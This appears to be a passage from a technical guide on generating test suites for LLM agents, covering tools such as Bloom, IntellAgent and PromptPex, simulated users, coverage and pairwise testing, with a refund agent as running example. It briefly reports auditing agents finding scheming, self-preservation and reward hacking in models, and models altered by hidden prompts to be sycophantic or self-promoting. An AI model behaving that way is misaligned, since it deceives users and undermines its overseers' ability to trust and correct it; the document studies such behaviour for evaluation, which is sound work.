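Nobody knows the true rate of sycophancy in a model, so these figures are hard to check. Gupta and colleagues therefore built ten altered models whose behaviour they knew. Each was an ordinary Claude model given a system prompt to make it behave oddly, for example by defending inanimate objects or deferring to users. They hid this prompt from the models that ran and judged the scenarios, then compared 50 runs of each altered model with 50 of its unaltered version, and did this three times.

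Bloom told the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases, even without example transcripts. The rate of defending objects, for example, was near 0% in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the traces and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences, but finding a regression is harder. The researchers used the same description of each behaviour to instruct the altered model and to seed Bloom. A refund agent that gets slightly worse after an update won't have been instructed with the tester's description, and its violation rate may rise by only a few percentage points.

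#### The effect of changing the models inside Bloom

Using a different model for ideation changes which scenarios the suite contains. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while the other two mostly asked about policy. Adding two politically charged example questions made the generated questions more charged on both sides. No setting produced many questions about culture, one of the three types the researchers wanted.

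The results also depend on which model plays the user. In another experiment, four models played the user in the same scenarios with three of the altered models. One altered model was supposed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, that altered model's average presence score was only about 1 point above the ordinary model's, compared with about 6 points when the other three played the user. Overall, Claude Opus 4.1 was best at separating the altered models from the ordinary ones.

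If the shop replaced both its simulator and the agent's model in March, a lower violation rate could mean only that the new simulator was worse at provoking violations. The team should change only one of them at a time and record the simulator's version with each result.

Changing the test's settings affects the rankings of targets less than the rates themselves, but it still affects them. In a test of whether four Claude models favour their own work, the researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, while the order of the other three varied.

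#### Scenarios that could go either way

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with a high or low average score gave similar results each time, while those with a middling average varied most. Small differences in the conversation could push their scores up or down. The pattern was the same when the researchers made small changes to a scenario instead of repeating it.

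The scoring scale explains only part of this result. On a scale from 1 to 10, five scores can average 1.4 only if most of them are close to 1, whereas an average of 5.4 can come from a mix of 1s and 10s. But it can also come from five scores of 5 or 6. For the shop, a scenario in which the agent sometimes pays before checking identity is more useful for finding where the agent is unreliable than one it always passes, but a single run of that scenario provides very little information.

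Bloom has two drawbacks for testing a business policy. It can't guarantee that two generated cases differ in exactly one detail, so the shop should write the $200.00 and $200.01 cases itself. Bloom also writes the target's system prompt and makes up the tool results, so in its usual form it tests how a model behaves in an invented job, but the shop wants to test its finished agent with its own prompt and tools.

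### IntellAgent: combining policies at random

The many scenarios generated from a behaviour description all concern one kind of conduct, but customers often raise several matters at once. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generates scenarios that combine them. The tool needs the agent's system prompt or a policy document, and the structure of the database the agent works with.

A language model first extracts the individual policies and gives each a difficulty. It then scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. The result is a graph in which the policies are nodes and the scores are the weights of the edges between them. To build a test, IntellAgent proceeds as follows:

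1. It draws a total difficulty at random from a chosen range.
2. It picks a starting policy, with the same chance for each.
3. It moves to a neighbouring policy, favouring those that often occur with the current one, and subtracts the new policy's difficulty from the total.
4. It repeats the third step until the total is used up.

The chance of moving from policy g to policy h is

P(h | g) = E(g, h) / Σₖ E(g, k)

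where E is the weight of an edge and the sum covers all neighbours of g. Suppose the model gives the $200 limit and the 30-day deadline a score of 8, and the limit and suspected fraud a score of 4. From the limit, the walk goes to the deadline with probability 8/12, or two thirds, and to fraud with probability one third. Most tests then resemble ordinary requests, but unusual combinations still occur.

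Another model turns the list of policies into a request and fills a database with matching records. It first writes the story with placeholders for people and orders, then replaces each placeholder with a record, so that the order the customer mentions exists in the database. In one retail example, a customer named Emma Jones asks to change her address. Partway through, she asks about her husband's recent order, which the agent must refuse to discuss, and then she returns to the address change.

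A simulated user then talks to the agent. IntellAgent tells this user how the agent ought to behave at each step, and the user ends the conversation when the agent succeeds or breaks a policy. A separate model checks the user's reason for stopping, and the conversation resumes if the reason is wrong. Knowing the expected behaviour helps the simulated user stop at the right moment, but it could also make the test too easy. For example, a simulated buyer who knows that the agent must confirm identity may offer proof before the agent asks.

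Levi and Kadar used IntellAgent to generate 1,000 tests for each of τ-bench's airline and retail settings, which have 50 and 115 hand-written tasks. The generated tests ranked six models much as τ-bench did. Success rates on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. However, six models is a small sample, and some agreement was likely because IntellAgent used τ-bench's policies, tools and database structure. The generated tests were also easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of the generated airline tests but only 46% of the original tasks.

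All the models did worse as the total difficulty rose, though at different rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was well ahead of GPT-4o mini on the airline tests up to level 10, and above that the two were about equal. Tests that each cover a single rule would not show this. All the models also had trouble following policies that require the user's consent. τ-bench doesn't check whether agents follow these policies, because it scores by outcome.

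### Choosing a varied set from many candidates

Language models asked for many test cases tend to repeat themselves. In *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) therefore generate far more cases than they need and keep a varied selection. Their method is for agents that answer questions from documents and tables, and it needs the documents and a description of the agent.

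They write each test specification in a format from behaviour-driven development, a way of planning software around what its users should experience. For the shop, one might look like this:

- **Scenario:** late refund request
- **Given:** an order delivered 31 days ago
- **When:** the buyer asks for a refund
- **Then:** the agent declines and explains the 30-day limit

Someone who can't program can read and correct this, which is the main attraction of the format.

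GPT-4o first writes 300 such specifications. The software then picks 30 one by one, each time choosing the specification that adds most to the set's variety and to the number of documents the set covers. It skips near-copies of specifications already in the set because they add almost nothing. The function that scores the set is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, so this step-by-step choice comes close to the best possible selection. The researchers then drop specifications that have no suitable documents, which usually leaves 10 to 15.

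Each remaining specification becomes ten conversations of seven questions each. The software finds relevant documents, links those that mention the same people or things, and follows the links to form chains of five documents. A model writes questions that follow each chain, so the agent has to combine several sources. People then have to check the questions and answers, because only 81% to 84% of the generated answers were correct before this check. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly will fail the test.

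Bhagat and colleagues report failure rates on generated tests about twice those on test sets written by people. That comparison is between particular scenarios, one with a failure rate of 63.2%, and an entire human-written set, which averaged 24.6%. In a fairer comparison, all the questions came from the same documents and people judged the answers. The agents failed the generated questions about 1.4 times as often as the human-written ones. The failure rates were 32.2% and 22.3% for questions about celebrities, and 44.0% and 32.2% for questions about sports.

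Ten people reviewed 15 specifications for an airline assistant and considered 84% realistic but only 65% relevant. The method also doesn't handle complicated questions about policy. The shop could borrow the format and the selection step, but it would have to generate the cases from its own rules.

### Extracting rules and inverting them

Many teams have no specification other than the agent's prompt. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract two things from that prompt: a description of valid inputs and a list of rules that every output must follow. It then writes the opposite of each rule and generates tests from both the rules and their opposites.

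Their running example is a prompt that labels the part of speech of a word in a sentence and must return a single label. An inverted rule would allow several labels, so the test generator looks for an input likely to elicit more than one, such as a sentence with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb. The generator uses the inverted rule only to find difficult cases, and the model under test should still follow the original rule.

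At the shop, inverting the rule "refund no more than $200" gives "refund more than $200". A scenario generated from the original rule might involve a buyer who wants $150 back, while one generated from the inverted rule might involve a buyer with a $260 order who says a colleague has already approved the full amount.

Sharma and colleagues tested 22 prompts on four models. For comparison, they asked GPT-5 directly for varied and demanding tests. PromptPex's tests caused more rule violations than GPT-5's in every model. Tests based on inverted rules caused more violations than those based on the original rules, with the largest increase in gpt-oss, the most capable of the four. Inverted rules are useful because strong models pass most ordinary tests.

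A high failure rate is a good sign only if the tests are valid. A model checked PromptPex's tests against the extracted description of inputs and judged almost all of them valid, but that description could be wrong. On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Many of the others covered cases the prompt had left open, such as what to do when a news article fits two categories. Developers can use these rules to find unclear instructions.

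PromptPex handles only single inputs and outputs. Microsoft extended the approach to agents with Agent-Pex, which extracts rules from an agent's prompt and tools, checks traces against them and can invert them to generate tests. *Willful Disobedience* describes the kinds of rule Agent-Pex extracts, which cover wording, the order of steps, forbidden pairs of tool calls and permitted values in a call. For the shop, `issue_refund` followed by `confirm_identity` would be a forbidden pair.

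Agent-Pex found 68 output rules and 36 rules about order in the τ²-bench airline setting. In a spot check of ten extracted rules, nine were faithful to the prompt and one had lost a condition. A lost condition can make a test unfair. For example, if "decline refunds after 30 days, except for recalled products" loses its exception, the test will penalise an agent that correctly refunds a recalled heater after 30 days. *Willful Disobedience* uses Agent-Pex to check existing traces in its experiments, so the published evidence that inverted rules make better tests comes mainly from prompts with a single reply.

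### Scripts, simulated users and simulated tools

Once a scenario exists, something has to play the customer and answer the agent's tool calls. The options differ in how well they repeat and how closely they resemble real use:

| Component | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages | The same words in every run | Cannot react to the agent |
| Simulated user | Wording and decisions vary | Answers questions and changes course |
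| Fixed tool outputs | The same result in every run | Covers only calls the tester foresaw |
| Programmed tools with a test database | The same result for the same calls and data | Records changes, such as a refund already paid |
| Simulated tools | Results may vary or contradict each other | Can answer any call, but may differ from the real service |

A script works well for a single message. Bloom supports this by having the ideation model write the exact prompts and the rollout model use them word for word. Longer scripts soon stop fitting the agent's replies. If the agent asks for a postcode and the next scripted line is "Yes, that's the right order", the rest of the conversation tests how the agent handles a customer whose answers don't match its questions.

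With simulated tools, a team doesn't have to build a copy of its systems. *SynthTools* (2025) compared programmed versions of 20 tools with versions simulated by a language model. The results matched in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. If errors were independent, a run with five tool calls would have about a 27% chance of at least one mismatch. Most mismatches arose because the two versions ran their checks in a different order, such as validating the details of a request before or after authenticating the caller. At the shop, a simulated refund tool might reject a call because the amount is too high when the real one would reject it because nobody had confirmed the buyer's identity. That would mislead the agent about what to do next.

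Error messages are another weak point of simulated tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used 50 real traces, half of them failures, to check simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. Tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the real server's codes and formats. Simulations also based on the real tools' past behaviour scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity. A team that has to simulate a tool should therefore collect examples of the real tool's failures first.

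The refund agent has only four tools, and the rules about amounts, dates and order of steps depend on exact tool results, so it is probably worth programming the tools to run on a small test database. Simulation is most useful for playing the customer.

### How simulated users differ from customers

Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated users with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks.

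| Measure | Study | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent succeeded | Zhou and colleagues | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Short messages | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Messages with a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 9.8% | 18.8% |
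| Failed runs in which only the user was at fault | Seshadri and colleagues | 62.2% | 40.0% |

Simulated customers can be easier for an agent to handle than real people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a person might write only that they need help with a return under the name Sarah. People also get angry when something goes wrong, whereas simulators politely try another approach. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. Four models trained specially to imitate users made it look worse, but the researchers attribute this to those models struggling to follow the task instructions.

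For the refund agent, this especially weakens the test of rule 1. If every buyer supplies all the identifying details in the first message, the suite never tests what the agent does when a buyer gives the wrong postcode twice and then demands a refund anyway.

More capable models aren't reliably better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, so a simulated customer's satisfaction is a poor guide to a real one's.

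Changing the model that simulates the user can change an agent's score as much as a new version of the agent might. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, changing only the simulated user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also measured how well simulated results predict results with people at six levels of difficulty:

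error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of this discrepancy may be an artefact of sorting the tasks by the outcome of five simulated runs. Some tasks in the lowest group may have had five unlucky runs, and the agent would have done better on a repeat whether the user was simulated or human.

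The simulation error also varied with the customer's dialect, from 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English to 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second, and this gap was widest among people aged 55 and over. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A shop that tests only with a simulator's default writing style could miss that its agent serves some customers worse than others.

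Real customers can also give up, but *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user in τ-bench can't abandon the goal in its instructions. The study compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records and found that the distortion was concentrated among customers who bought nothing. Tests of the refund agent have a similar problem. Some real buyers would leave when asked for proof of identity, or accept a repair, but a simulated buyer with the goal "get a refund" keeps asking.

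Better instructions improve simulators only sometimes. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt of one simulator, GPT-5 mini, to reflect what they had learned about people. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and it became worse at predicting the agent's success. Seshadri and colleagues got better results from a prompt that limited politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups with the largest gaps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes SimulatorArena, a 2025 project that tests simulators by comparing the ratings they lead to with human ratings. Zhou and colleagues report that, in that project, the two sets of ratings agreed more closely when simulators received a profile of the user.

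Both studies are limited because the participants were playing a part, with no money at stake and no real problem to fix, and because each study used one agent for its main results. Even so, both found that simulated customers are too polite and that the choice of simulator affects the score. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping simulated users for the full suite and running a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area with people, to check whether the conclusions hold. The shop could ask its support staff to play the customer in 20 of the scenarios, using the kinds of messages they receive every day.

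### Hostile cases that go missing

Rule 2 is about fraud, so testing it requires someone to play a fraudster. Safety filters, which can also shorten the list of classes, and a model's own safety training can interfere with this. A filter may block a request for a convincing story from an account thief, or the model may write a milder story about an honest customer who has recently moved house. The milder story is still in the right format, so no error appears.

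ASSERT's guidance says this silent kind of failure is the most common and can occur at several stages. The generator may leave out adversarial cases, so that most of the test suite is harmless. A simulated user with a hostile goal may give up at the first refusal. The judge may refuse to read harmful content and miss the violation. Each of these lowers the measured violation rate and makes the agent look safe even though it hasn't been seriously tested.

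The guidance recommends using less restricted models to generate tests, simulate users and judge results, or the lowest filter settings where such models aren't available. It doesn't recommend removing filters from anything that customers use. The advice is based on the developers' experience, and they give no figures for how many cases are lost. For the many teams that have access only to filtered models, the guidance suggests reviewing the output with this problem in mind.

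Some tools deliberately leave out hostile cases. PromptPex, for example, filters out malicious inputs and concentrates on valid ones, leaving deliberate attacks to other kinds of testing. A team that uses it to generate tests of ordinary requests still needs another source of fraud test cases.

People can write that part of the suite. The shop's fraud investigator could turn ten past incidents into scenarios, changing the names and card details and including the excuses that worked. A model can then be asked to vary the amounts, products and wording, which it is less likely to refuse than a request to invent a fraud.

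Reviewers should read the generated cases before the run and some of the traces after it. Before the run, they can count how many cases in the fraud class contain an actual attempt at fraud. Afterwards, they can check whether the simulated fraudster persisted when the agent asked for identification. As with Bloom's altered models, the team can also run the fraud cases on a copy of the agent instructed to ignore rule 2. If that copy passes most of them, the cases are too mild.

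## Coverage: how much of the specification a test suite exercises

A language model can write hundreds of scenarios for the refund agent and still leave part of the shop's policy untested. Coverage measures how much a suite exercises:

coverage = items that at least one test exercises / items in the set

A coverage percentage means little unless readers know what is being counted. Coverage of 90% could refer to the clauses of a policy, the types of customer or the lines of code, and the same test suite can score very differently on each.

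### Five kinds of coverage

Suppose the shop has a suite of 60 cases, 20 for each rule. The agent should withhold the refund in every case. All the buyers are polite, and all the tools work.

| Kind of coverage | The set | This suite |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | The three rules in the specification | 3 of 3 |
| Behaviour classes | The six classes that follow from the rules | 4 of 6 (no buyer has a right to a refund) |
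| Combinations of conditions | 5 request types × 4 kinds of user × 3 tool states | 5 of 60 |
| Regions of meaning | 12 clusters of similar messages from past customers | 3 of 12 (most buyers are returning headphones) |
| Distinct failures | Different faults behind the failed runs | 1 (in all 14 failed runs, the agent counted the 30 days from the wrong date) |

This suite covers every clause, yet an agent that never paid a refund could pass it. A different suite of 60 valid requests, one for each combination of conditions, would fill the grid in the third row but exercise only two behaviour classes. It would never test fraud or a late request.

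Software finds regions of meaning by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouping nearby prompts into clusters. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose this method as a substitute for counting the paths through a program, because a prompt has no branches to count. They also suggest counting categories that people choose, such as task types and language styles, and measuring how varied the outputs are.

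The number of distinct failures a suite finds is hard to express as a share of the agent's faults, because nobody knows the total. The number also depends on the agent as much as on the suite, since a faultless agent would produce no failures however good the tests were.

For the other kinds of coverage, the tester has to decide when a case counts. Counting from traces is safer than counting from labels, because a case labelled "suspected fraud" may contain no attempt at fraud. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five coverage measures for agents, based on the tools, decision paths, states, boundary values and models that the tests reach. Teams can compute coverage from existing traces without paying for new runs. If none of the shop's 60 traces contains a call to `hand_to_person`, either the fraud cases are too mild or the agent is not following rule 2.

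Programmers usually use "coverage" to mean code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured this for ten popular open-source agents. They looked especially at the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and carries it out. On average, the developers' own tests ran only 44% of these lines and 41% of the branches, and the share of lines ranged from 5% to 93% across the agents. Code coverage and specification coverage can't replace each other, because a suite can exercise all three refund rules without running the code for a malformed tool call, or run every line without requesting a $201 refund.

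Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure coverage of the prompt that describes the code instead of coverage of the code itself. Tests generated with prompt coverage as a guide found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. They studied programs that a model writes from a task description, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

### Choosing conditions and filling the grid

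Stratified generation divides the possible cases into groups by their conditions and writes some cases for each group. ASSERT's guidance recommends conditions that could realistically change the system's behaviour, so that the results show where it fails as well as how often. For the shop, a refund tool that times out is a good condition because the agent may try again and pay twice, whereas the colour of a returned jacket is unlikely to affect what the agent does. Testers can also draw conditions from the product itself, as with the bank agent whose authorization check protected only one of its services.

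The shop might choose these dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Behaviour class | The six classes |
| Request type | Faulty item, wrong item, missing parcel, change of mind, double charge |
| User | Cooperative, forgetful, impatient, argumentative |
| Tool state | All tools work; the order lookup fails once; the refund tool pays but reports a timeout |

The full grid has 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 cells, but some may make no sense. For example, a missing parcel has no delivery date, so day 31 is undefined. This is another gap in the policy, which the shop could close by counting from the promised delivery date. That would keep all 360 cells. Other combinations are impossible. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested an in-car assistant that recommends places to go, and wrote rules to remove such combinations, such as a type of cuisine in a request for a car repair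 shop.

The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly as features are added. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, and that testing them all at five seconds per test would take more than 20 days. Their grid for the in-car assistant had 13 features and more than 11 million combinations.

Pairwise testing is a common way to keep the number down. Instead of every full combination, the suite has to contain every pair of values from two different dimensions at least once. The shop's grid contains 119 such pairs:

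6×5 + 6×4 + 6×3 + 5×4 + 5×3 + 4×3 = 119

Each case covers six pairs at once, one for every two of its four dimensions. The suite needs at least 30 cases, more than the 20 this might suggest, because there are 30 pairs of a behaviour class and a request type and each case contains only one of them. In general, the minimum is at least the product of the sizes of the two largest dimensions.

Thirty cases are also enough here. With the values of each dimension numbered from 0, there is one case for each class *i* and request type *j*. Each case uses user number (*i* + *j*) mod 4 and tool state number (*i* + 2*j*) mod 3, where "mod" means the remainder after division. These cases cover all 119 pairs. Free tools can generate sets that cover all pairs in larger grids. In an example from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, ten tests cover every pair of component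 choices across 72 possible computer platforms.

If the shop can't run even 30 cases, ASSERT recommends covering each important behaviour class at least once before testing any combinations. It also recommends starting with a few dimensions and adding others after looking at the generated cases.

### What pairwise testing misses

Suppose the agent pays twice only when the buyer complains of a double charge, the buyer is impatient and the refund tool reports a timeout. Every two of these conditions appear together somewhere in the suite above, but all three may not, because the suite contains only 30 of the 60 combinations of request type, user and tool state. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 cases.

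How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger real faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. In earlier studies they reviewed, testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge. On the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning errors but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

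NIST concludes from such data that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values where strong assurance matters. The shop's grid has four dimensions, so covering all combinations of four values would mean running all 360 cells.

Even that may not be enough for some software. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), which used train-control programs with artificial faults, pairwise tests detected 52% of the faults on average, and tests of all four-way combinations detected only 60%. The study suggests that tests that account for timing might do better. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. A conversation with an agent is such a sequence,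 and rule 1 is partly about order, so the high NASA figures are probably too optimistic for the refund agent.

More recently, *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images by damaging the image, the wording of the question, or both. One model still gave the correct answer, "Black", when the image was slightly blurred or the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. The full grid had 400 combinations for each question. Among the questions where two Qwen models passed all 40 single-change tests, the models failed 26% to 29% under at least one combination. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests, so an average score would have hidden almost all of the problem.

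Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. Pairwise selection found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the most severe damage found 65% to 68%, and starting with combinations that had caused failures in other models found about 80%. The shop could similarly keep its 30 pairwise cases and choose its remaining tests near combinations that have caused problems before, such as those with a payment timeout.

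### Near-copies and repeated failures

A full grid can still contain repetitive tests. If the model writes every late request as a story about headphones on day 45, the cells differ in little but their labels. According to ASSERT's guidance, a common mistake is to accept weak or generic cases just because the pipeline finished.

Software can remove near-copies by comparing embeddings. Sorokin and colleagues discard any new test whose similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. With a business policy, however, requests for $200.00 and $200.01 are almost identical in meaning but fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the filter would probably delete one of the most useful tests in the suite. The shop could avoid this by exempting its boundary cases.

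Repetition can also inflate the count of failures. If 50 runs fail with the same date error, the shop has only one thing to fix. Sorokin and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which keeps the tests closest to causing a failure and recombines their features. On average, it found about 2.5 times as many failures as other methods. To measure variety, they pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters and counted the clusters each method reached. In safety tests of DeepSeek-V3, the search reached 79% of the clusters and random testing reached 89%. With GPT-5-Chat, which was harder to break, the search reached 98% and random testing 96%. A method can therefore produce many more failures without finding more kinds of failure.

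### ASSERT's coverage study

Microsoft tested whether ASSERT's intermediate steps, systematisation and behaviour classes, produce better suites than generating tests more directly from the same written intent. The study compared ASSERT with an in-house baseline that Microsoft describes as comparable, using three target models and five behaviours: social scoring, sycophancy, task adherence, tool-use governance and unsafe health guidance.

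| Measure | ASSERT relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Share of the intended behaviour space covered | About 1.2 times |
| Cases in which the model did something worth inspecting | About 1.5 times |
| Separation between stronger and weaker systems | More than 4 times |
| Saturated cases, in which every model behaved the same way | About half as many |
| Distinct failure patterns | About twice as many |

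Microsoft calls the last result directional because labels for types of failure are harder to keep consistent than measures of coverage or of the separation between models. One reviewer might count "refunded before the identity check" and "refunded after a failed identity check" as one pattern, while another might count them as two. The evidence suggests that ASSERT found more patterns, but the factor of two is not a reliable estimate.

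The other figures are also hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't describe the baseline or give the number of cases or the uncertainty of any result. A fourfold separation could mean a gap of 40 points instead of 10, or 4 instead of 1. Microsoft also doesn't say who defined the intended behaviour space. If the definition came from ASSERT's own behaviour classes, ASSERT had an advantage, since it generated its tests from the same list. Coverage itself improved modestly, by about a fifth.

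Microsoft's main explanation is that coverage is largely decided before test generation begins, because an underspecified behaviour leads to an underspecified test set. This is plausible, but the study compared whole pipelines, so a better generation step could have produced some of the gain.

Having fewer saturated cases, which nearly every model passes, helps when comparing models. It matters less to a team testing new versions of a single agent. Every decent model may decline a refund on a year-old order, but a shop should keep that case so that it finds out at once if a new version fails it.

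### Auditing models against their developers' own specifications

Some AI companies publish specifications for their models, so outsiders can test the models against them clause by clause. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testing 16 models from six developers. For each clause, GPT-4.1 invented situations, turned them into prompts and helped select 20 that would draw out both good and bad answers. OpenAI later published its own audit, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

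| Audit | Document | Clauses | Prompts | Prompts per clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecEval | OpenAI's Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 20 |
| SpecEval | Anthropic's constitution | 49 | 980 | 20 |
| SpecEval | Google's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot | 23 | 460 | 20 |
| Model Spec Evals | OpenAI's Model Spec | 225 | 596 | 2.6 |

One of the two audits of the Model Spec divides it into 46 statements, and the other into 225 "focus areas". VeriSpec, the tool that looked for contradictions in the document, worked with 405 rules. The document changed between these studies, but much of the difference comes from how each team divided the text into clauses. Anyone testing the shop's agent has to make the same choice. The shop's first rule is a single sentence that contains a permission, a $200 limit and an identity check. A team that counts it as one clause can report full coverage without testing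 the identity check.

Ahmed and colleagues mainly asked whether a company's models follow its own document, as judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Like Bloom's elicitation rates, these figures don't describe ordinary use. The scores also depend on how well each clause is written. One clause in the Model Spec requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which Ahmed and colleagues see as a fault in the clause. Testing every clause therefore adds misleading failures like these as well as real ones.

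Guo and Wolfe cover every section of the Model Spec that concerns text, with fewer than three prompts per focus area. They call this a "low-resolution view" and plan to add more prompts. GPT-4o complied with 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often their situations arise. The prompts are also simple everyday requests without tricks, and OpenAI tests agentic behaviour separately with internal evaluations.

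Outsiders often can't tell which clauses those other evaluations cover. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent. The card discusses sandboxes and avoiding destructive actions on data, but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. A table listing each clause beside its tests would show which clauses are covered, and the shop could keep one for its own policy.

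### Rules that nobody wrote

All of these audits start from the specification, so they can't reveal a rule that is missing from it. Suppose a buyer has two orders for the same kettle, one faulty and one fine. The agent confirms the buyer's identity, finds both orders and refunds the wrong one. The refund is for $90, on day 12, with no sign of fraud, so the agent has followed all three rules. A suite could cover every clause, every class and all 119 pairs without including this case. The shop never wrote down that the agent must refund the order the buyer complained about, because that seemed too obvious.

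Testers can find such cases by starting from the agent's tools instead of its rules. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, use a language model to list the sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly trigger and identify how each could go wrong. For instance, a search might return several matches, and the agent might pick one without asking the user. The model then turns each sequence into concrete test cases.

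Chen and colleagues used this method to estimate what existing safety benchmarks leave out:

1. They turned each benchmark case into a short safety rule that prevents the failure in that case, and reduced the rules to a small set.
2. They generated 500 new cases for each environment.
3. They added the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time, and removed every new case that the agent now handled safely.
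4. They counted the cases that remained unsafe as uncovered.

They report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour remained uncovered across three benchmarks. The figure depends heavily on the agent. In five environments from one benchmark, 28% to 46% of the cases remained unsafe with Qwen3-32B, compared with 7% to 13% with GPT-5. The method also counts a case as uncovered when the agent has the right rule in its prompt but disobeys it. The results are therefore better for comparing test suites on the same agent than for estimating how much a benchmark misses.

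The number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited, so Chen and colleagues don't claim to measure completeness. Instead, they plot how the share of situations found changes as they add test cases. The share rises at first and then levels off. It is reasonable to stop using a generator once the curve flattens, but the flattening may only mean that the generator can't produce new kinds of cases.

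Open-ended auditing can go further still. Anthropic built its open-source auditing tool, Petri, because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. Earlier versions of Anthropic's auditing agents looked for scheming and self-preservation in Claude models. In a joint exercise with OpenAI, they also found reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. An auditor talking to the refund agent might pose as a buyer with two kettles because it noticed that `find_order` can return two results. Whether it tries this is partly luck, so a clean audit doesn't measure how much of the specification was tested.

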